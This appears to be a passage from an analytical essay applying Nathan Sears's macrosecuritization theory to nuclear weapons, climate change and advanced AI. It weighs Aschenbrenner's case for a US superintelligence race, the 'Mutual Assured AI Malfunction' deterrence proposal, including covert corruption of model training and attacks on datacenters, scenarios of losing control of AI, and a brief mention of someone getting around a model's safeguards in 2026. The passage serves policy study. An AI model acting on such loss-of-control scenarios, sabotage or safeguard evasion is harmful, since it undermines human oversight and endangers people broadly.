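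Scoring the outcomes would be harder. Sears's full definition requires an adequate response to "reduce or neutralize" the danger and ensure humankind's security. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but the remaining weapons could still cause a catastrophe. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. On that view, two of Sears's four successes, non-proliferation and nuclear winter, would not count as successes.

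### Which comes first, the rivalry or the story?

In Sears's account, background conditions favor one story or the other, and the story that prevails shapes how the great powers behave. When national securitization prevails, rivalry leads them to put their own power and security ahead of humankind's security. A realist would reverse the causation and argue that states which already fear each other will describe any new weapon in national terms, whatever scientists tell them.

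The atomic case gives the realist some support. Soviet spies had been reporting on the Manhattan Project for years, and Stalin made the Soviet bomb program a top priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan for international control. If Stalin never considered such control, national securitization did not have to overcome a competing view in the Kremlin that the bomb threatened humanity.

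Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation either. In the spring of 1972, the United States was bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming, yet the two governments still signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the missile-defense treaty. To show that stories have their own effect, we would want a case in which the story changed while the rivalry stayed the same. The late 1980s come fairly close, since Mikhail Gorbachev spoke of the common interests of humanity and agreed to deep cuts in nuclear weapons. But he was changing most other Soviet policies at the same time, so the cuts might have had other causes.

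Climate change does not fit either side's account well. When governments signed the UN climate convention in June 1992, the Soviet Union had dissolved and great-power rivalry was weaker than it had been for decades. The United States still refused binding limits on emissions, largely because of their possible cost. Sears can explain this refusal through the interests of domestic actors, but it does not look like a case in which fear of a rival outweighed fear for humanity.

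### Failure without an enemy

Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain such cases by how people think about time. Modern politics and the system of sovereign states generally rest on the assumption that the future has no end. A warning that humanity's time may run out therefore also challenges that system, because separate states seem badly suited to preventing the end. State officials tend to respond by "eternalizing" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this response in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate debates of 1987 to 1992.

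In an earlier paper, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) applied the idea to the nuclear age, arguing that a world of nuclear-armed sovereign states cannot last. If people come to see their time as finite, they will move toward some form of international hierarchy. Otherwise, they will underrate the danger, and nuclear war will become more likely.

This explains the climate talks better than Sears's theory does, since it doesn't depend on rivalry. But it predicts more failure than has occurred. In 1987, the first year their climate case covers, the same sovereign states agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Officials did not eternalize that danger, perhaps because industry could replace the chemicals at a tolerable cost.

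*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds more directly on Sears and asks why nuclear weapons still exist. It attributes this partly to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how dangerous it is. In 1945 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. By the time the threat was widely recognized, states had built alliances and military plans around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. The attachment to deterrent routines that Lewis-Jones describes would make giving it up even harder.

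The other part concerns the purpose of nuclear weapons. Many people believe they make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that without nuclear weapons a major war would come once in 50 years on average and kill 50 million people, and that with them it comes once in 200 years and kills a billion. Nuclear weapons then raise the average toll from 1 million deaths a year to 5 million, but they lower the chance of a major war during a president's four-year term from about 8 percent to about 2 percent. Each president therefore has a reason to keep them, until the war comes. People alive today get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and future generations.

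Opinion surveys suggest that few people reason this coldly. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war might well kill them, yet most do not list it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986, the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues reported that this was because people thought of nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt that they could do nothing about it. People can therefore believe the warning and still put off acting on it, even if they don't prefer the nation to humanity.

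Sears expects the same thing to happen if governments cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. The spraying would make it tempting to keep emitting greenhouse gases, and if a war or a pandemic interrupted it, temperatures could soar.

Sears also says that people will use nuclear weapons sooner or later, which is a stronger claim than the rest of his argument needs. It holds if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. If the risk started at 1 in 200 and halved every 20 years, the chance of there ever being a nuclear war would be only about 13 percent. Nothing guarantees such a decline, but arms control and better warning systems are attempts to produce one without abolishing the weapons.

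Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, finds a similar pattern without using securitization theory. When a technology is new, states are uncertain about its effects and differ widely in their capacity to use it, so they have trouble agreeing on strong rules. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then earlier choices are locked in. The British International Studies Association's summary of his article gives the example of the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s, which closely followed the softer arrangements of the 1960s and 1970s. The summary concludes that it is quite often either too early or too late for a good solution.

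Biological weapons may have been one of the exceptions. By 1969 governments had studied them for decades and had a fair idea of what they could do, but neither superpower had made them central to its defense.

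## Should advanced AI be framed as a threat to nations or to humanity?

Artificial intelligence was the only one of Sears's three main cases still unfolding when he wrote. The abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* dates the case from 2014. That year, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of machines far more capable than people, and governments held their first UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

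Sears judged AI a failure in a dissertation he defended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the United States and China both signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that mentioned possible catastrophic harm. Neither is an adequate response, but by then the warning had reached the audience that Sears thought decisive.

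Belfield recalls in *Nathan Sears* that in early 2023 Sears was proposing a paper called "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics", about a "superintelligence" scenario and a "doomsday machine" scenario. Sears died before he could write it. The title borrows from a book by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argued that great powers compete even when they only want to be safe, because none can be sure what the others intend. The first scenario was presumably about people losing control of an AI system. The second was probably about states handing their weapons over to machines, since "doomsday machine" is the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's name for a device that would automatically kill everyone if an enemy attacked.

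### The case for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. He set out the strategic case in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 of Iraq's. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

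Aschenbrenner also argued that a large lead would make AI development safer. He accepted that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, and that a developer might have to stop for six months at a critical point to check them, or move much of its computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead would have time to do this, but one only two months ahead would probably keep going for fear of what its rival was doing.

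Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", and his reason deserves an answer. He argues that the superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheater would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. A treaty would therefore need inspections that could catch a secret project early. Aschenbrenner would rather secure the lead first and offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept limits on proliferation and rules on safety in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the benefits.

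The deal is the weaker part of the plan. A government has the most reason to attack when it learns it is about to fall behind for good, and Aschenbrenner himself expected the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". The country promising noninterference could also soon break its promise without consequences.

The choice of referent object, nation or humanity, can change whether a country should race to build superintelligence. Suppose that racing carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and killing everyone, while holding back carries a 30 percent chance that a rival builds superintelligence first and subjugates the country. Someone protecting the nation would count conquest and extinction as equal losses and prefer to race. Someone protecting humanity would count only extinction. If the rival's attempt would also carry a 10 percent risk of extinction, holding back carries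 a 3 percent risk (10 percent of 30 percent) and is clearly better. But if the rival is careless enough that its attempt would carry a 50 percent risk, holding back carries a 15 percent risk, and someone protecting humanity should race too.

Aschenbrenner's plan can therefore be defended as serving humanity, provided that China would be much more reckless than the United States. He raised that possibility but gave little evidence for it. The abuses he listed, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs, are better evidence of how the Chinese government would use superintelligence than of how carefully it would build it. And if each country could verify that the other was holding back, the 30 percent would shrink too.

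### Deterrence in place of a race

A national security framing can also lead to nearly the opposite advice. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that governments should view AI "through a national security lens", but rejected an American crash program to build superintelligence, which a congressional commission had proposed in 2024 on the model of the Manhattan Project. China could watch the site by satellite, they wrote, and would not wait to be dominated or to find out whether the Americans had lost control of the AI.

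They expect China to sabotage such a project, and the United States to do the same to a Chinese one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with spying, then move to covert interference, such as corrupting a model's training. It would next turn to open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, missiles. Large datacenters are hard to hide and very expensive to bury. If every government knows that its rivals can stop it, none has much reason to try for a monopoly.

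Hendrycks and his coauthors think this deterrent already exists without any treaty. They would strengthen it with an understanding that nobody fortifies datacenters, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable. They would also use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They have no faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Yet they hope the standoff will end with several countries jointly supervising a slow development of superintelligence.

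This proposal doesn't fit either of Sears's two stories. It is meant to protect the nation, but it counts uncontrolled AI as a threat alongside rival states and terrorists, and it calls for restraint from great powers. Its main difficulty is knowing when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from research that people do with AI's help. A company can move gradually from one to the other, so a rival that waits for certainty may strike too late, but striking early may start a conflict between nuclear powers over ordinary research. Sears had concluded that the balance of power could no longer keep humanity safe, and he would probably have seen this proposal as another version of that balance.

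### What the national story does to a lead

*Situational Awareness* uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three of them about the race with China and only one clearly about AI as a danger to the species. These counts show that Aschenbrenner emphasized national security, but he also thought an American lead was the best way to protect humanity.

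Sears's theory leads to a different kind of objection, about what officials do once they accept the national framing, whatever its author intended. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to spend part of its lead on safety. But officials who have heard for years that second place means the end of the country will not easily agree to slow down when they are ahead. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, and the Manhattan Project carried on. Officials may not even know that they are ahead. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor when the United States was in front.

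Framing advanced AI as a threat to nations would also make it harder to fall back on cooperation later. A pause or a joint international project needs some trust, and two governments that have each described the other as a mortal enemy will have little. Secrecy would also move decisions away from people who might object. The atomic scientists who wanted international control ran into this problem in 1945, when officials and generals were already in charge of the subject.

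Aschenbrenner's premises also support an agreement. If superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence, every nuclear power has a reason to stop anyone else from getting it. None can be sure of getting it first, so they might all prefer that nobody gets it. An agreement would also be easier in one respect than it was in 1946, because no country would have to give up a weapon it already had.

Companies have been willing to pay for work on superintelligence, which undermines a related argument that a pause would be easy. That argument assumed that only governments could afford the work, so states would only need to decline to fund it. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that private corporations were financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Stopping these projects would cost their owners a great deal, so the domestic interests that Sears's theory treats as an obstacle are now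 large.

### Whether the other story could win

Governments might still reject humanity securitization for AI. Aschenbrenner neglected the alternatives to a race, but they might not be achievable. If so, persuading national security officials to take the dangers seriously could be the best option left, especially under a government that distrusts talk of AI safety and listens to its generals.

The hopeful case is that experts can persuade governments to act, as scientists helped to do on the ozone layer. In some ways AI researchers start from a better position than climate scientists did. Company leaders have publicly said that their products might cause human extinction, which makes it awkward for them to deny the danger later, as oil companies did. Halting the most advanced AI work would also directly affect far fewer people than ending fossil fuel use. But experts have pushed governments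 toward weapons as well as toward controls. The physicist Leo Szilard urged the United States to investigate the bomb and later campaigned to control it, while Edward Teller spent decades arguing for bigger weapons and missile defenses. Aschenbrenner named both men as models for his own circle.

Time is a harder problem. Governments can negotiate quickly, as they did when the American plan for atomic energy went from first draft to a United Nations vote in about a year, but that plan failed. If superintelligence is only a few years away, supporters of an agreement would probably need to secure a temporary slowdown first, which would take much of the same persuasion as the agreement itself.

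A better answer to pessimism about a global pause is that governments can regulate AI without declaring anybody's survival at stake. They can require tests before release, set technical standards and make developers liable for harm. If these measures are available, that pessimism does not justify a national race, which would put them at risk by making every delay seem to help the enemy. Wæver preferred this kind of ordinary politics, but here too it may be too slow.

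### How Americans describe the danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied the stories American institutions tell about AI. They chose 25 public statements and reports from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press, including Aschenbrenner's essay. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded which codes appeared together.

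In government texts they found two ways of talking. One names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, and the other describes possible harms and proposes to manage them. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" only once. The contrast is clearest between two official documents:

| Share of all coded passages | "Militarization" | "Regulation" |
|---|---|---|
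| National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 10.67% | 3.34% |
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | 1.60% | 20.32% |

The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Scientists and technical groups mostly said that humanity needed protecting, although they too differed in tone. The one-sentence statement on extinction that company leaders signed in 2023 treated AI as a threat that calls for exceptional action. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, described a catastrophic risk to humanity and called for governance to manage it.

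Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether AI is framed as a threat to nations or to humanity matters less than how people describe the danger and what they do about it. A government afraid of biological attacks on its own country might make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would make everyone else safer too. It might make AI companies guard the files that contain their models so that China can't copy them, which would also help keep them from terrorists. Framing AI as a national threat harms humanity when it leads states to turn AI into weapons, cut corners to stay ahead, or attack a rival's datacenters. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to describe the dangers as risks to manage, and eventually to handle AI through ordinary policy.

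This is a useful correction to Sears, whose theory depends mostly on whom the story protects, but the evidence for it is weaker than the argument. A commission on national security will naturally write about adversaries, and 25 hand-picked texts cannot show how common each story is in the country. The study also did not measure the texts' effects, and its point about good side effects is based on examples, most of them hypothetical. Governing by risk has dangers too. Hobson and Corry criticized Sears on the grounds that risks never run out, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that a politics of risk can make insecurity feel permanent.

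### Whether the great powers mean the same thing

Sears's theory requires great powers to agree that a threat exists. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, doubt that the United States, the European Union and China are even discussing the same object when they talk about AI safety. They analyzed official texts from 2023 to 2025 by sliding a window 15 words wide along them and noting which words fell inside it together. They scored each pair by how much more often the words met than chance would predict. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both, the score is

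ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

It is 0 when two words meet only by chance, and 1 when neither appears without the other.

In the European texts, the closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" (0.517), as one would expect of product law. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), which is how an engineer thinks of safety. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and its closest neighbor was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang infer that cooperation fails because each government regulates something different under the same name, and that better technical coordination cannot fix this.

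The American finding is fragile. Judging by the published scores, the American texts yielded only about 2,000 windows, compared with roughly 7,400 for the European ones. "Robustness" appeared in 15 of the American windows. The window moves one word at a time, so a single use of a word can appear in up to 15 windows, and "robustness" apparently occurred only once. The European result is much more reliable, because "health" appeared in 975 windows.

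Even if all three results hold, they make agreement less difficult than Guo and Zhang suggest, because two governments can want the same restriction for different reasons. A Chinese official worried about public order and an American official worried about hackers might both want to keep an AI system that finds software flaws away from criminals. They would have to agree on the system and the limit, which is hard, but they could do so without sharing a philosophy of safety.

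### The American controls of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, moving the United States from talking about AI as a security matter to acting on it. According to Reddy's (2026) *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing as the most important in the order.

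Ten days later the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, apparently because Amazon had reported that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the decision was arbitrary, and it is hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company.

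The legal basis was export control. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the rule is a poor fit, partly because a person who might use a model has only potential access to answers it hasn't yet generated, and the agency in charge has said that potential access is not a release.

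On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly settled the rest of its framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

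These measures mostly fit the framing of AI as a threat to nations. Security agencies wrote the test and kept it secret, and the ban targeted foreigners. Stretching a law written for other purposes also comes close to what the Copenhagen School means by an extraordinary measure. But the government acted first and explained little, whereas in the theory an official persuades an audience before breaking the rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells allow for this, noting that officials can also securitize an issue simply by treating it as a threat.

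In June 2026, national securitization slowed the release of models from two leading American companies, although a crude reading of Sears would predict that it only speeds AI up. But the controls restricted who could use finished models without limiting how powerful the next ones could be. A government intent on winning a race might well do the same, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is useful to the United States but dangerous to it in foreign hands. Stratfor also treated AI as a race when it criticized the controls, warning that they could hand Chinese rivals a victory. When both sides of a policy dispute argue about how to beat China, they can easily neglect whether the models are safe for everyone.

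Despite their countries' rivalry, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise did not include inspections, and each government had selfish reasons to want it. It is relevant to Sears's "doomsday machine" scenario but does not limit the AI systems that either country may build.
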